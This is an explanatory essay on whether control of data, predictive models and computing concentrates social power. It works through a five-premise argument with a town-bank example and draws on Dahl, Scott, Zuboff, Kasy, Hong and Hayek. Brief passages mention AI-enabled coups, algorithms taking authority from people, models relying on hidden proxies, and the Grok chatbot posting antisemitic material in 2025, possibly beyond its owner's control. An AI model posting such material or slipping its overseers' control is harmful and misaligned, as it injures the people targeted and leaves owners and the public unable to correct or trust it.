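# Does controlling the computers mean controlling society? Data, prediction and the concentration of power

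## The claim and its five steps

Many writers on technology and politics argue that power in a society moves towards whoever runs its computers. They start from the fact that firms and public bodies now keep digital records of a large part of what people do, and use software to forecast from those records and act on the forecasts. The argument can be shortened to the slogan that in a computable world, whoever controls the computer controls society. A computable world means a society recorded in machine-readable form closely enough for models to predict it and for software to act on it. The slogan summarises several related arguments, not one writer's position, and writers disagree about what exactly passes to the people who run the computers.

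The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given the popular version of the claim. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2018, he warned that the people who own the data would decide the future (Lloyd Parry, 2018, *Data doom*, for the news agency AFP). Two years later, he returned there with a mock equation: biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack" humans. He argued that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their decisions, then manipulate those decisions, and finally make them (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). The Gestapo and the KGB wanted this ability, he said, but lacked the biological knowledge and computing power.

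Jamie Susskind, a British barrister who wrote a book on the subject, comes closest to the slogan. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he predicted that those who control the most powerful technologies will increasingly control everyone else. Oxford University Press's page for his book, *Future Politics*, names the likely holders of this control as big technology firms and the state. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a narrower complaint about money, which people can have without having power. In KCRW's *Jaron Lanier*, a radio station's account of an interview, he describes wealth collecting "with whoever has the biggest computer". On the website Edge, he objects that translators whose work feeds AI systems are adding to other people's fortunes.

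The full argument has five premises, though these writers rarely set them out separately:

1. Firms and public bodies record most of life as data.
2. The records allow them to predict what people will do.
3. Prediction allows them to steer people, which means changing what people do by changing what a system shows, offers or decides.
4. Only a few hold the means to do this on a large scale.
5. Those few can direct the means to ends of their own choosing.

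Suppose a town has one bank and a few hundred shops. The bank's payment terminals log every sale, and the bank uses a model to score each shop on how likely it is to repay a loan. Shops with good scores get cheap credit. The bank also tells owners how to improve their scores, such as by opening longer hours or switching to a wholesaler the bank prefers, and the owners comply. If no other lender serves the town and the bank's directors can set the scoring rules as they like, the directors have a large influence over how the town trades, even though they own none of the shops.

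The argument fails if any one premise is false. If half the shops deal in cash, the bank has nothing to score them on. If the records are complete but shops mostly fail because of a burst pipe, a divorce or a new bypass, the scores will predict failure hardly better than guesswork. If the scores are excellent but the owners can live off their savings, the bank knows who will fail but cannot get anyone to behave differently. If a second lender has the same records, an owner who dislikes the bank's terms can borrow there instead. And if the bank rents its scores from a software firm that refuses to alter the formula, or a court forbids conditions about wholesalers, the directors cannot use the system to steer the shops as they choose.

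Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that support for one step between an AI failure and human extinction does not carry over to the whole chain. If each of the five premises here had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The premises are not really independent, since better records usually help prediction, for example, so this figure is a warning against overconfidence rather than an estimate.

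The conclusion could be true even if this argument for it fails. A bank without rivals can refuse credit to owners it dislikes without using a model. Susskind's example is a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit or park illegally. The car constrains its passengers regardless of what its maker knows about them. Showing that people are hard to predict therefore answers the five-step argument, but does not show that the owners of computers lack power.

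### Two senses of "computable"

In mathematics, a function is computable if some mechanical procedure could calculate it. The standard account comes from a 1936 paper in which Alan Turing described an abstract machine. As the blog (Roughly) Daily explains, whatever that machine can calculate counts as computable. A function can therefore be computable even if calculating it would take too long, cost too much or require unavailable data. Princeton University's course page *5.3 Universality* adds that any general-purpose computer can perform any computation that another can, a result that made such computers possible.

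That result makes it hard to draw a political conclusion from the mathematical sense. Given enough time and memory, a shopkeeper's laptop can calculate everything a data centre can, so computability in principle gives no owner an advantage over another. Owners gain an advantage from speed, from holding the records, and from connecting their machines to something that matters, such as a loan book or a news feed.

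The argument needs the practical sense, in which a thing is computable if somebody can predict it well enough, and soon enough, to act on the prediction. A thing can be computable in either sense without being computable in the other. A simple formula gives the time a coin takes to fall from a tower, but the trade magazine KMWorld lists air temperature, wind, a shift in the tower and a passing pigeon as things that would spoil a really accurate forecast. Conversely, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve certain well-defined problems, but this doesn't protect the shopkeepers, because scoring their loans is not one of those problems.

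Laugero, in *Speed and Spread*, an essay on the history of computation, uses "computable world" in roughly the practical sense. His examples are a parcel that arrives in its promised window and a satellite navigator that predicts the arrival time to within a minute or two. People have arranged roads, clocks and warehouses so that such forecasts come true, and they can steer what they can forecast. Laugero also believes that nature itself has a computable structure. He may be right, but the claim about power does not depend on it. Even if human beings were impossible to simulate in principle, their spending could still be predictable enough for a bank to profit. This practical computability is a matter of degree, and it will differ between payments and friendships, or between next week and the next ten years. Prediction trials can test how far it extends, and they have found limits that Harari's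 equation leaves out.

### Records, models and compute

The recording step is usually called datafication, which means turning activities, people and relations into digital records that someone can store and analyse. Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, trace the term to a 2013 book on "big data" by Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, who distinguished it from digitisation. Scanning a page digitises it, and datafication happens when software turns the scanned image into words that people can index and search. Datafication began in business, above all in the management of supply chains, and Mejias and Couldry note that commerce still generated more data than the recording of human life did.

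Somebody has to choose the categories in which data are recorded, and whatever does not fit them is left out. Mejias and Couldry describe this for networks, where anything that nobody has represented as a node does not exist within the network. In the town, the bank's records include a shop's daily sales but not the fact that the owner's neighbours would lend her money in a bad month, which may matter more to whether she repays. Firms can narrow such gaps by moving the activity itself onto systems that record it, as when people who used to hail taxis in the street start to book them through an app. Mejias and Couldry add that corporations and states own or control most of the infrastructure for turning activity into data, and theorists such as Shoshana Zuboff and Maximilian Kasy have built accounts of power on that fact.

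A predictive model is a program fitted to past data that estimates an unknown or future outcome. To build one, the bank might take a thousand old loans and list for each the shop's turnover, its rent, its years in business and whether the owner repaid. The software starts with arbitrary weights on the first three facts, compares its estimates with what happened, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats. It can then estimate a new shop's chance of default, perhaps 12%, based on how often similar shops defaulted before. The estimate doesn't explain why a shop might default, and it becomes outdated when the town changes. The large language models behind chatbots are also predictive models, fitted to enormous amounts of text to estimate which fragment of text comes next.

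"Compute" usually means the chips, data centres and electricity used to fit ("train") models and then run them. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, lists more compute among the drivers of AI progress, alongside better algorithms and larger, better datasets. Models vary enormously in how much compute they need. The bank could fit its scoring model on an office computer in seconds, while the leading AI models take data centres. This matters for the premise that few hold the means, because the means differ from case to case. In the town, the scarce resource is the sales record, and a world shortage of chips would hardly affect the bank.

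### Power, and what it is not

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition that others still quote. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl gave the example of a man on a street corner who "commands" the traffic to keep to the right. Every driver does so, but the man has no power over them because they would have kept right without him. A policeman who sends the same cars down a side street does have power over the drivers.

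Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that people respond in a certain way if the powerful party acts, and p₂ the probability that they respond that way if it does not. The amount of power is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

If a professor's threat to fail a student raises the chance that the student reads a book over the holidays from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. If the threat doesn't change that chance, M is zero.

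The measure shows why forecasting alone is not power. Suppose 20 out of every 100 shopkeepers would close on Sundays in any case, and the bank's model correctly names all 20. The forecast is perfect, but M is zero because the bank hasn't changed what anyone does. Now suppose the bank offers cheaper loans to shops that close, and 60 do. M is now 0.4, but the model may have contributed nothing, because an untargeted offer might have had the same effect. If the bank could get 65 closures by aiming the same money at the owners most likely to respond, M would rise to 0.45. Prediction would account for only 0.05 of that, and cheap credit for the rest. People who talk loosely about algorithms often credit the model with the whole effect.

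Dahl doubted that such numbers could be added up. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to rank the two, because they differ in the conduct affected, the number of people and the size of the change. Control over society can't be measured on a single scale either, so anyone making the claim seriously has to say whose behaviour changes, in which matters and by how much.

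Dahl's M does not depend on whether an effect is intended. Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* starts instead from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. If a video service changes its ranking and teenagers happen to sleep less, the service has power over them by Dahl's measure but not by Russell's definition. The steering premise requires only Dahl's notion, while the premise that the few can direct their systems requires something closer to Russell's.

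Wealth and knowledge belong to what Dahl calls the base of power, the resources a party can draw on. The base is inert until someone uses it, for instance by making a threat or a promise. Domhoff treats great wealth as one of four visible signs of power that researchers use, along with who holds the important offices, who wins disputes and who has a reputation for power. None of the four is reliable alone. Market share can mislead in a similar way. A bank with nine-tenths of a town's loans has little power over owners who could move to a rival in an afternoon, while a lender with a tenth of them may have considerable power over shops that nobody else will lend to. Unused resources are harder to judge. *A Philosophy of Computational Absolutism*, on the personal blog matt.sh, discusses the idea that computation makes might, then complains that companies with over two billion users never switch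 off their services to bad governments. The companies may be declining to use a power that they have. Or they may have found that governments can hurt them more, in which case they had less power than it seemed.

### Who "controls the computer"

A controller is anyone who can decide what a computing system does. In the town, four parties could claim that role. A cloud company owns the machines. A software firm operates the model that runs on them. The bank's directors set the objective, and the scores depend on whether they ask for the fewest missed payments or the highest profit. A government or an electricity supplier can shut the system down, though neither can make it do anything in particular. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, an essay in political science, sets out a view that the essence of power is the ability to restrict outcomes. By that standard, a party that can shut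 the system down has a great deal of power, even if it cannot use the system to score shops.

Titles are a poor guide to who is in charge. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials obey at once, but every one of those policies came from the head of the sales department. We can find out who is in charge by looking at who wanted what first and what happens when the parties disagree. The old habit of looking to the state may not help either. An article in Truthout questions the assumptions behind it, including that only the state could force people to do things and that the state did most of the surveillance.

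It is also possible that nobody is in charge. Susskind rejects this because he holds that the people who own and operate algorithms still control them, even if they do not understand how the algorithms work. Harari is less sure. He pictures a bank that can tell a refused applicant only that "the computer says no", because no human could follow the calculation, and he describes authority as passing from people to algorithms. Taken literally, that would make the slogan false, since there would be no "whoever" in control. It is also hard to reconcile with his other fear, that a new Stalin will use the same technology to watch everyone. Both can be true only if a ruler can direct a system he does not understand. Perhaps he can, provided he is able to check whether it gives him what he asked for, but that would be hard if his information comes through the same system.

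The word "the" in the slogan implies a single computer, but the world has many, controlled by competing firms and states. Whoever controls one of them gains a share of power that the others will contest, unless that one outweighs all the rest, as it might in the AI-enabled coups that some researchers fear. Counting owners can also overstate competition. If all five lenders in a town buy their credit scores from the same software firm, a shopkeeper refused by one can expect the same answer from the other four.

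## Why social theorists link data and prediction to power

### Making a society legible

Rulers kept records of their subjects long before there were computers. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the best-known account of what they gained from this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which he later summarised in the Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). Scott says rulers wanted legibility, meaning that an official who had never been to a place could tell its people, roads and fields apart.

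People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher can't use them because several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its inhabitants with their wealth, land and ages, about a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott treats those fractions as a measure of how far the Florentine state reached. The Tuscans knew what the list was for, and it failed largely because they stalled.

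A state that knows little about its subjects may demand too much, so that people flee or revolt, or too little, so that men and money go unused. It also depends on local guides, who may mislead it. Scott's argument therefore supports the premise that organisations record life as data. It also links those records to power, because a ruler with good records no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to inform him.

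The records also leave things out. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony sorted trees into five size classes, worked out the timber in each, and replanted whole forests to suit their tables, with straight rows of spruce or pine of the same age. Yields held steady for nearly a century, then fell steeply, because the underbrush, dead wood and insects that the tables left out had been building the soil. Villagers had lost fodder, thatch and medicines well before that. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that people gain by working in one place for years, which such schemes push aside.

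Levy (2010), in a reply to Scott's essay, argues that Scott's planners reshape society until it is easier to know, and that they often succeed well enough for their administrative purposes. This differs from Friedrich Hayek's view, which was roughly that planners fail because they know too little. Levy's point matters for the prediction premise because how predictable people are depends partly on what someone with power has already made them do. For example, if the town's bank cannot score shops that deal in cash, it can make card terminals a condition of its loans.

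Legibility can also help the governed. In Cato Unbound's summary of the same exchange, Donald Boudreaux argued that standard names and measures let strangers trade over long distances, and Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect places it cannot see. People also change their behaviour in response to being measured. France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The state had power over how they built by Dahl's measure, but not by Russell's, because it wanted revenue and did not intend to make houses darker.

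Scott thought that large firms simplify as much as states do, except that their simplifications have to be profitable. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) extend his argument to machine learning. They describe it as an engine of classification, like a bureaucracy, but one that sorts people very differently. A clerk's category usually has a name, such as "widow" or "tenant", and the people in it can find each other and object to it. A model may group people by a pattern that nobody has named, which makes it harder for them to organise. In *High-Tech Modernism*, Janeway (2023) replies that the idea best fits advanced and more or less liberal economies, and that it should take more account of what machine learning cannot do.

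### Power that needs no forecast

Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", or the way the world is built. A speed limit is a law, which drivers can break if they are willing to risk a fine. A speed bump is architecture, and it affects everyone who drives over it. Software is also architecture, and its owner can change it quickly. Lessig's example was America Online, then a large internet provider, whose software limited chat rooms to 23 people, so members could not address a larger crowd there even if they were willing to break a rule.

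Susskind's self-driving car is a similar example. Lessig's argument supports at least the part of the steering premise about what a system allows, and it doesn't depend on any forecast. Lessig also pointed out that governments can regulate the people who write code, which complicates the question of who is in control. In 1994, for example, the US Congress required telephone companies to design their own networks so that the police could tap them.

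In *Technological Power in the Networked Age*, Rahman distinguishes three ways a technology firm can hold power over others. Transmission power comes from carrying goods or data, as Amazon does for the publishers and retailers that depend on its warehouses and deliveries. Gatekeeping power comes from controlling access to something the firm does not own, as Google Search does for the web. Scoring power comes from producing ratings that other people act on, such as those employers use to screen applicants or those judges use when setting bail.

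Amazon could make a publisher's books hard to find without predicting anything. Even scores need not be accurate to give power. Rahman recalls that before the 2008 crash, credit rating agencies wrongly rated toxic mortgage securities "AAA", and investors moved enormous sums because of those ratings. A score gives its issuer power when enough people accept it, even if it is wrong. This complicates the five-step argument as it stands, because its second premise requires predictions that work.

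Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who studies technology and marginalised groups, distinguishes computing power from platform power. Platforms give an organisation publicity, whereas what she calls Big Computing runs its records, staffing and services. In *An equitable society depends on holding Big Computing firms to account*, Gangadharan (2021) calls computational infrastructure "the new oxygen", as data have been called "the new oil". A charity loses some of its audience if it leaves a social network, but it cannot operate without its computing provider. She adds that people who rely on public services often have no choice about the software, because the agency that houses or treats them has already adopted it.

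Her distinction supports the premise that few hold the means, but it gives less support to the premise that those few can direct the institutions that rely on them. A cloud company could bring a hospital to a halt, but it could not easily choose which patients the hospital treats. Gangadharan argues that dependence grows into control as providers take over more of the work, because public bodies lose the ability to judge what they are buying and the public loses the ability to contest it. Her evidence is stories from fieldwork, which show that this can happen but not how common it is. One of her remedies is to plan the exit from a contract in advance, so that the agency has an alternative if it stops using the system.

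### Data as something taken

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) links prediction to influencing behaviour more closely than any of these. In her account, Google discovered in the early 2000s that it could predict which advertisements people would click next from data left over from their searches, such as what they clicked and how they phrased things. She calls this data behavioural surplus. Google used it to sell advertisers a better chance of a click, and other firms copied Google. Competition to predict better led them all to gather more data, of more kinds, and they eventually found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. Her favourite example is the game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses for each player the game brought to their premises.

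She calls the result instrumentarian power. As she describes it, its holders use sensors, screens and prompts to get people to behave profitably, and do not care what those people believe. A totalitarian state, by contrast, uses terror to control what its subjects believe.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that firms take data from human life much as colonial powers took land. Firms move friendship or work onto systems that record it, then have to persuade everyone that the records are raw material, free for anyone to take. Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that users accept unread to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out, in Spanish, to people who could not understand it. They do not claim that the violence is comparable. The comparison explains how a few firms came to hold so many records, but it does not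 show that those firms can steer anyone, since a company can profit from data about people without ever changing their behaviour.

*Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), Evgeny Morozov's essay for *The Baffler*, argues that Zuboff's book mistakes ordinary capitalism for a new species of it. In his view, firms collect data because they compete for profit, and if spying stopped paying they would find another way to make money. On his reading, Zuboff would be satisfied by a company that charged subscriptions and left its users' data alone, however much power it had over its workers or suppliers. Zuboff's book suggests a reply. An old-fashioned manufacturer needed the public as customers and employees, which gave each side some power over the other, whereas users are neither customers nor employees of a firm that sells predictions about them. This difference is real, though commercial television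 had the same arrangement with its viewers. Morozov seems right that the power is not new, but it could still be large, and his criticism bears more on the remedy than on whether the power exists.

Cory Doctorow made a more damaging criticism in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Advertising firms tell their clients that they can change minds, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Critics who repeat these claims in alarm are still relying on the firms' own marketing. Doctorow thinks that much apparent persuasion is only accurate targeting. A firm that shows fridge advertisements to people who are already shopping for a fridge will sell fridges without changing what anyone wants. In Dahl's terms, the firm takes credit for p₁, the probability of a sale with the advertisement, without subtracting p₂, the probability of a sale without it.

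A defender can answer that a small average effect still matters when a firm applies it to a billion people, and that advertisers would hardly keep paying for something that didn't work. But advertisers can fool themselves for a long time, and only experiments can measure how big the effect is. The criticism also applies only to the idea that firms reshape what people want, not to a lender's power to refuse a loan or a marketplace's power to hide a product. Doctorow himself worries a great deal about monopoly.

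### Who picks the objective

The economist Maximilian Kasy, who teaches machine learning theory at Oxford, defines AI in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward. A social media feed may maximise clicks on advertisements, and a hiring program may minimise the chance that new staff will join a union. Somebody has to choose the reward and, "quite literally, type into their computer" what it is.

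People want different things, so no reward for an AI system will suit everyone, and whoever chooses the reward will tend to choose one that suits themselves. Building the system requires data, computing infrastructure, technical expertise and energy. Kasy calls these the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production, and concludes that whoever controls them sets the objectives of AI. His argument supports the premise that few hold these means and, above all, the premise that those few can direct them.

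Kasy also argues that some familiar harms come from systems doing what their owners want. A feed promotes outrage because outrage sells advertisements, he says, though engineers tend to look for an error in the system. Likewise, an insurer's model that screens out people likely to fall ill is working as intended. He thinks that talk of errors, and of machines turning on humanity, distracts from a conflict between people.

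His explanation of why the means are in few hands comes from statistics. In a companion essay, *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025), he uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's errors to the resources that go into it. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated one version in 2022:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of adjustable parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. L₀ is the error that no model can eliminate, because language is partly unpredictable. The researchers put the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. With those values, halving the error due to model size takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the error due to limited text takes about twelve times as much text. Training larger models on more text also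 takes more computing. Kasy infers that no firm could win the race with clever algorithms alone, and that the expense shut out universities and other non-commercial groups. OpenAI had raised 57.9 billion dollars by July 2025.

The formula can also support a less worrying conclusion. If each improvement costs much more than the last, a rival with far less money may end up only slightly behind. That small gap might decide a contest to sell the best chatbot, but it would not matter to the town's bank. Kasy also accepts that in many fields data are a tighter limit than computing power. Economists, for instance, have only one example of the United States after the crisis of 2008, and more computing power cannot produce another. The people with the most computing power therefore do not necessarily hold the data that matter in a given field.

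Kasy is more persuasive on why individuals cannot protect themselves by keeping their data private. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease. It can ask volunteers for their medical records and promise them differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to the results that nobody can tell whether a given person took part. The volunteers risk almost nothing by agreeing, but the insurer still learns the pattern and can then refuse everyone who fits it, including people who never gave it any data. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, adds that a person is "close to a redundant data point" even for predicting that person. If a bank's model can assess a shopkeeper from her neighbours' sales figures, withholding her own does not protect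 her. Kasy concludes that people can govern data only collectively.

### What the reviewers made of it

Autor admires Kasy's book but raises the objection most economists would raise. Firms use data, computing and expertise to make all sorts of products, and customers who dislike a product do not buy it. He asks why AI needs a political economy when breakfast cereal does not. Kasy's answer, which Autor accepts, is that AI firms got their materials by something like enclosure, in which landowners turned England's common fields into private property. Millions of people wrote encyclopedia entries, answered strangers' questions and posted photographs without pay, and hardly any of them imagined that a company would train a model on all of it.

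Enclosure kept villagers' cows off the land, but encyclopedia entries and photographs remain available after they are copied to train AI. Autor calls this true but "practically meaningless" if models trained on people's work then take away their livelihoods. He may be right about the livelihoods, but that is a loss of income, so the enclosure analogy supports a claim about who gets rich from AI better than a claim about who controls whom.

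Autor also asks whether Kasy's argument is specific to AI or would apply to any concentrated corporate power, and finds no full answer in the book. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Kasy said that without democratic control AI would in many ways amplify existing concentrations of wealth and power. Kasy thus comes close to conceding Morozov's point, but adds that these technologies reach further than most earlier ones.

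Reviewers on the left had fewer doubts. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* opens with an algorithm that denied mortgages to Black applicants in 2019, and calls this a design choice. That stretches the framework a long way, because unequal refusals do not show what the lender told the system to maximise. A lender that aimed only at repayment could produce them without anyone having chosen the inequality. Calling that a design choice means counting the failure to choose something better as a choice.

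Two reviewers disagree about Kasy's treatment of explainability, the question of whether people can understand why a system decided as it did. Kasy wants operators to explain what their systems maximise, instead of explaining individual decisions, so that the public can argue about the goal. Spring Magazine, a Canadian socialist publication, considers this his greatest contribution to progressive movements. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, thinks the book goes wrong here, because a network trained to maximise engagement may rely on hidden proxies or accidental patterns that nobody could guess from its stated goal. Publishing its code and all its parameters would not necessarily help.

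Tao's point matters for the fifth premise because it puts Kasy's owner in the position of Harari's ruler, directing a system he does not understand. Kasy's reply is that different algorithms give roughly the same answers to a given prediction problem, so the political choice is which problem to solve. That seems right for a loan score but is less convincing for a chatbot, whose behaviour comes from a mixture of next-word prediction and ratings by human judges. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, began to post antisemitic material. Kasy cites this as a case of an owner's values entering a model. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with its users, which Autor treats as an excuse. We cannot tell from the posts alone whether the owner got what he wanted or lost control of the system.

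The reviewers mostly don't discuss another gap in Kasy's argument. Control of a necessary input may bring only a veto, like the one the electricity supplier has over the town's bank. If a chip supplier, a hospital with the records and a team of engineers each hold something that a medical AI system needs, any of them can stop the project but none can dictate its goal, so they will have to bargain over it. Kasy's conclusion follows more easily when one firm holds all the inputs, or can buy the ones it lacks from sellers who don't care how it uses them.

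### Who loses the right to decide

While Kasy writes about the people who set the aim of prediction, the media scholar Sun-ha Hong is more concerned with the people it is applied to. In *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion* (2023), he argues that data-driven prediction works mainly by taking away discretion, meaning the practical ability to make everyday decisions and to define one's own situation.

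Suppose a shopkeeper's sales have dropped because the council dug up the road. She used to explain this to the bank's manager, who could believe her or not. Now the bank uses a model's score to decide whether to lend to her, and her explanation cannot affect the decision. The bank has gained the right to say what her situation is. It would have that right even if the score were accurate, so Hong does not think that removing bias from the data would solve the problem. The choice of what to measure matters too, because a police force that forecasts street crime but ignores wage theft has decided whose conduct needs watching before it makes any forecasts.

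Hong also observes that a system that makes people more predictable to an employer or a police force often makes life less predictable for those people. For example, a café might forecast its customer numbers hour by hour and call in staff to match. The owner stops paying for idle afternoons, but the waiters bear more of the uncertainty about customers, because they no longer know on Monday whether they will work on Thursday.

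People also lose control of the records they make. Hong's *Control Creep* describes a law firm in Calgary that in 2014 used data from a client's Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, to help show that an injury had made her less active. She chose to offer the data, but once courts and insurers get used to such evidence, they may ask for it from people who would rather keep it private.

Interviews with police officers partly test Hong's argument. Marciniak interviewed at length seven officers in a British force that used automated scores to pick out likely repeat offenders. The officers questioned the scores and still used their own judgement, but they valued the scores partly because decisions that followed them were easier to defend. *The uberization of policing* likewise found that many officers knew about the errors and biases in the data and had become sceptical of the software, and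 that a few were reluctant to use it at all.

This is evidence against the idea that the software, or the company that sells it, has taken over from the police. It is consistent with Hong's view that the people who judge will keep their discretion while the people they judge lose theirs. Officers are poorly placed to tell whether the people they judge have lost discretion, and they may also like to think of themselves as in charge. The remark about defending decisions gives Hong some support, because a decision that is easier for an officer to defend is probably harder for a suspect to contest.

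Hong's argument supports the steering premise if steering means deciding things about people. It fits less well with the premise that only a few hold the means to steer. If he is right, those who gain power include every café owner with scheduling software and every police force with a list of scores. Power has then shifted from the people being judged to those who judge them, without becoming concentrated in one place.

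### Owners with limited choices

All of these writers face the objection that the owners of computers are not free either. Kasy himself says that engineers and managers have to maximise profit, whatever their personal qualities, and he therefore sees little use in ethics courses for programmers. But if the goal has to be profit, the owners are not choosing what their systems are for. A bank director who used the credit model to punish shops she disliked would lose good customers, annoy the shareholders and perhaps end up in court.

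Kasy can reply that this is no comfort to anyone whose interests conflict with the bank's profits. That is a good answer to people who think markets make the power harmless, but it changes the conclusion. Competition for profit would then determine how the shopkeepers are treated, and the directors would be well paid to do what it requires.

Owners also differ greatly in how much shareholders and competition constrain them. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so no group of shareholders can remove him for giving up some profit. Firms can also weaken competition. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but Kasy points out that they could leave and still reach those friends if networks connected to each other, as telephone companies do. The networks' owners prevent this, creating what he calls "artificial natural monopolies". Once leaving is hard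 enough, an owner can collect more data or offer worse terms without losing many users.

Law can bind owners more firmly than markets do, as the wiretapping rule did, if somebody enforces it. Rahman doubts that regulators can keep up with the firms they watch. He prefers structural limits on the business, such as publicly owned alternatives or a rule that Amazon may not sell its own goods on the marketplace it runs. A government strong enough to impose such rules would itself be one of the controllers. Kasy looks to more groups for pressure, including unions, journalists, consumers and judges. In the long run, he wants the people affected by a system to help set its objective, for instance through panels chosen by lot, but he does not say how such a panel would prevail over a company with reason to resist it.

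This kind of reasoning can explain how records or software would give one party power over another. It can also separate things that the slogan treats as the same, such as having a veto over a system and choosing its goal. But it cannot measure how large any of these effects are. Scott can explain why a window tax alters houses, but finding out how much it alters them requires counting windows. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on forecasts that change what they forecast, proposes measuring a digital firm's power by how strongly its predictions alter the behaviour they are about. This performative power is the largest average change in a population's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A firm with none can still profit by learning what people already do, while a firm with a great deal can also move people towards whatever behaviour is most profitable.

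## Economic models of when decisions move to the centre

The town's bank can make good decisions for the shopkeepers only if it knows roughly what they know. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central office could ever know that much about an economy. The argument began with socialism, and some economists have reopened it because of AI. Economists have also built models that specify when a business does better if its head office makes the decisions.

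### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a country whose state owned every factory, mine and machine. People could still use money to buy shoes and bread. But nobody would buy or sell a blast furnace, so blast furnaces would have no prices, and planners could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel it used.

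In a thesis on the debate, Dahdah sorts the socialist economists' answers into two groups. Some wanted to solve a huge set of simultaneous equations for every price and quantity, while others wanted to find the prices by trial and error. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who took the second view in the 1930s, proposed that planners start with arbitrary prices, then raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods that piled up. Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme.

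Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that both groups took for granted the information they needed. He wrote that everyone in an economy makes plans, and that the dispute was about who should make them. He accepted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a shipper earns his living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that will be gone next month. Such knowledge is spread among millions of people and quickly goes out of date. Statisticians cannot pass it on, because they lump together goods that differ in place or quality, even though those differences may matter to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot".

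That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of this information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

In 1967, Lange answered that he could now put his equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market a pre-electronic computing device. Two governments considered something similar. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the price of more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Chile began a smaller version using telex in 1971, and the 1973 coup ended it. Neither attempt is much evidence of whether computers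 could plan an economy.

Lange's answer addresses the speed of calculation, but Hayek worried mainly about the information planners would have to feed into the computer. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) adds that Hayek also thought markets produced new information, which a faster computer would not supply. Murphy separates Hayek's problem from Mises's in *Can AI Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, a Mises Institute podcast episode. A planner might somehow learn everything the shipper and the estate agent know and still have no prices for blast furnaces.

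*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle. Hayek allowed that one mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as the market. His case therefore depends partly on how well people can collect and process knowledge, which technology can change.

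### Who should own the cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) put Hayek's argument into a model of a single business. One of their examples is a chain with a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. In the model, the parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they earn money and bargain over how to split it.

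Ownership matters because it affects each side's bargaining power. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it without headquarters, so she can expect a good share of whatever her effort brings in. If headquarters owns the café, she can't make that threat, so she will expect a smaller share and may make less effort.

Central ownership has an advantage too, because headquarters can run the cafés as a single system, for example by moving staff or stock between them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the balance with two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one, and it is at least 1. The second number, α, is the fraction of the value her effort produces with headquarters that she could still get by running her café alone, and it lies between 0 and 1.

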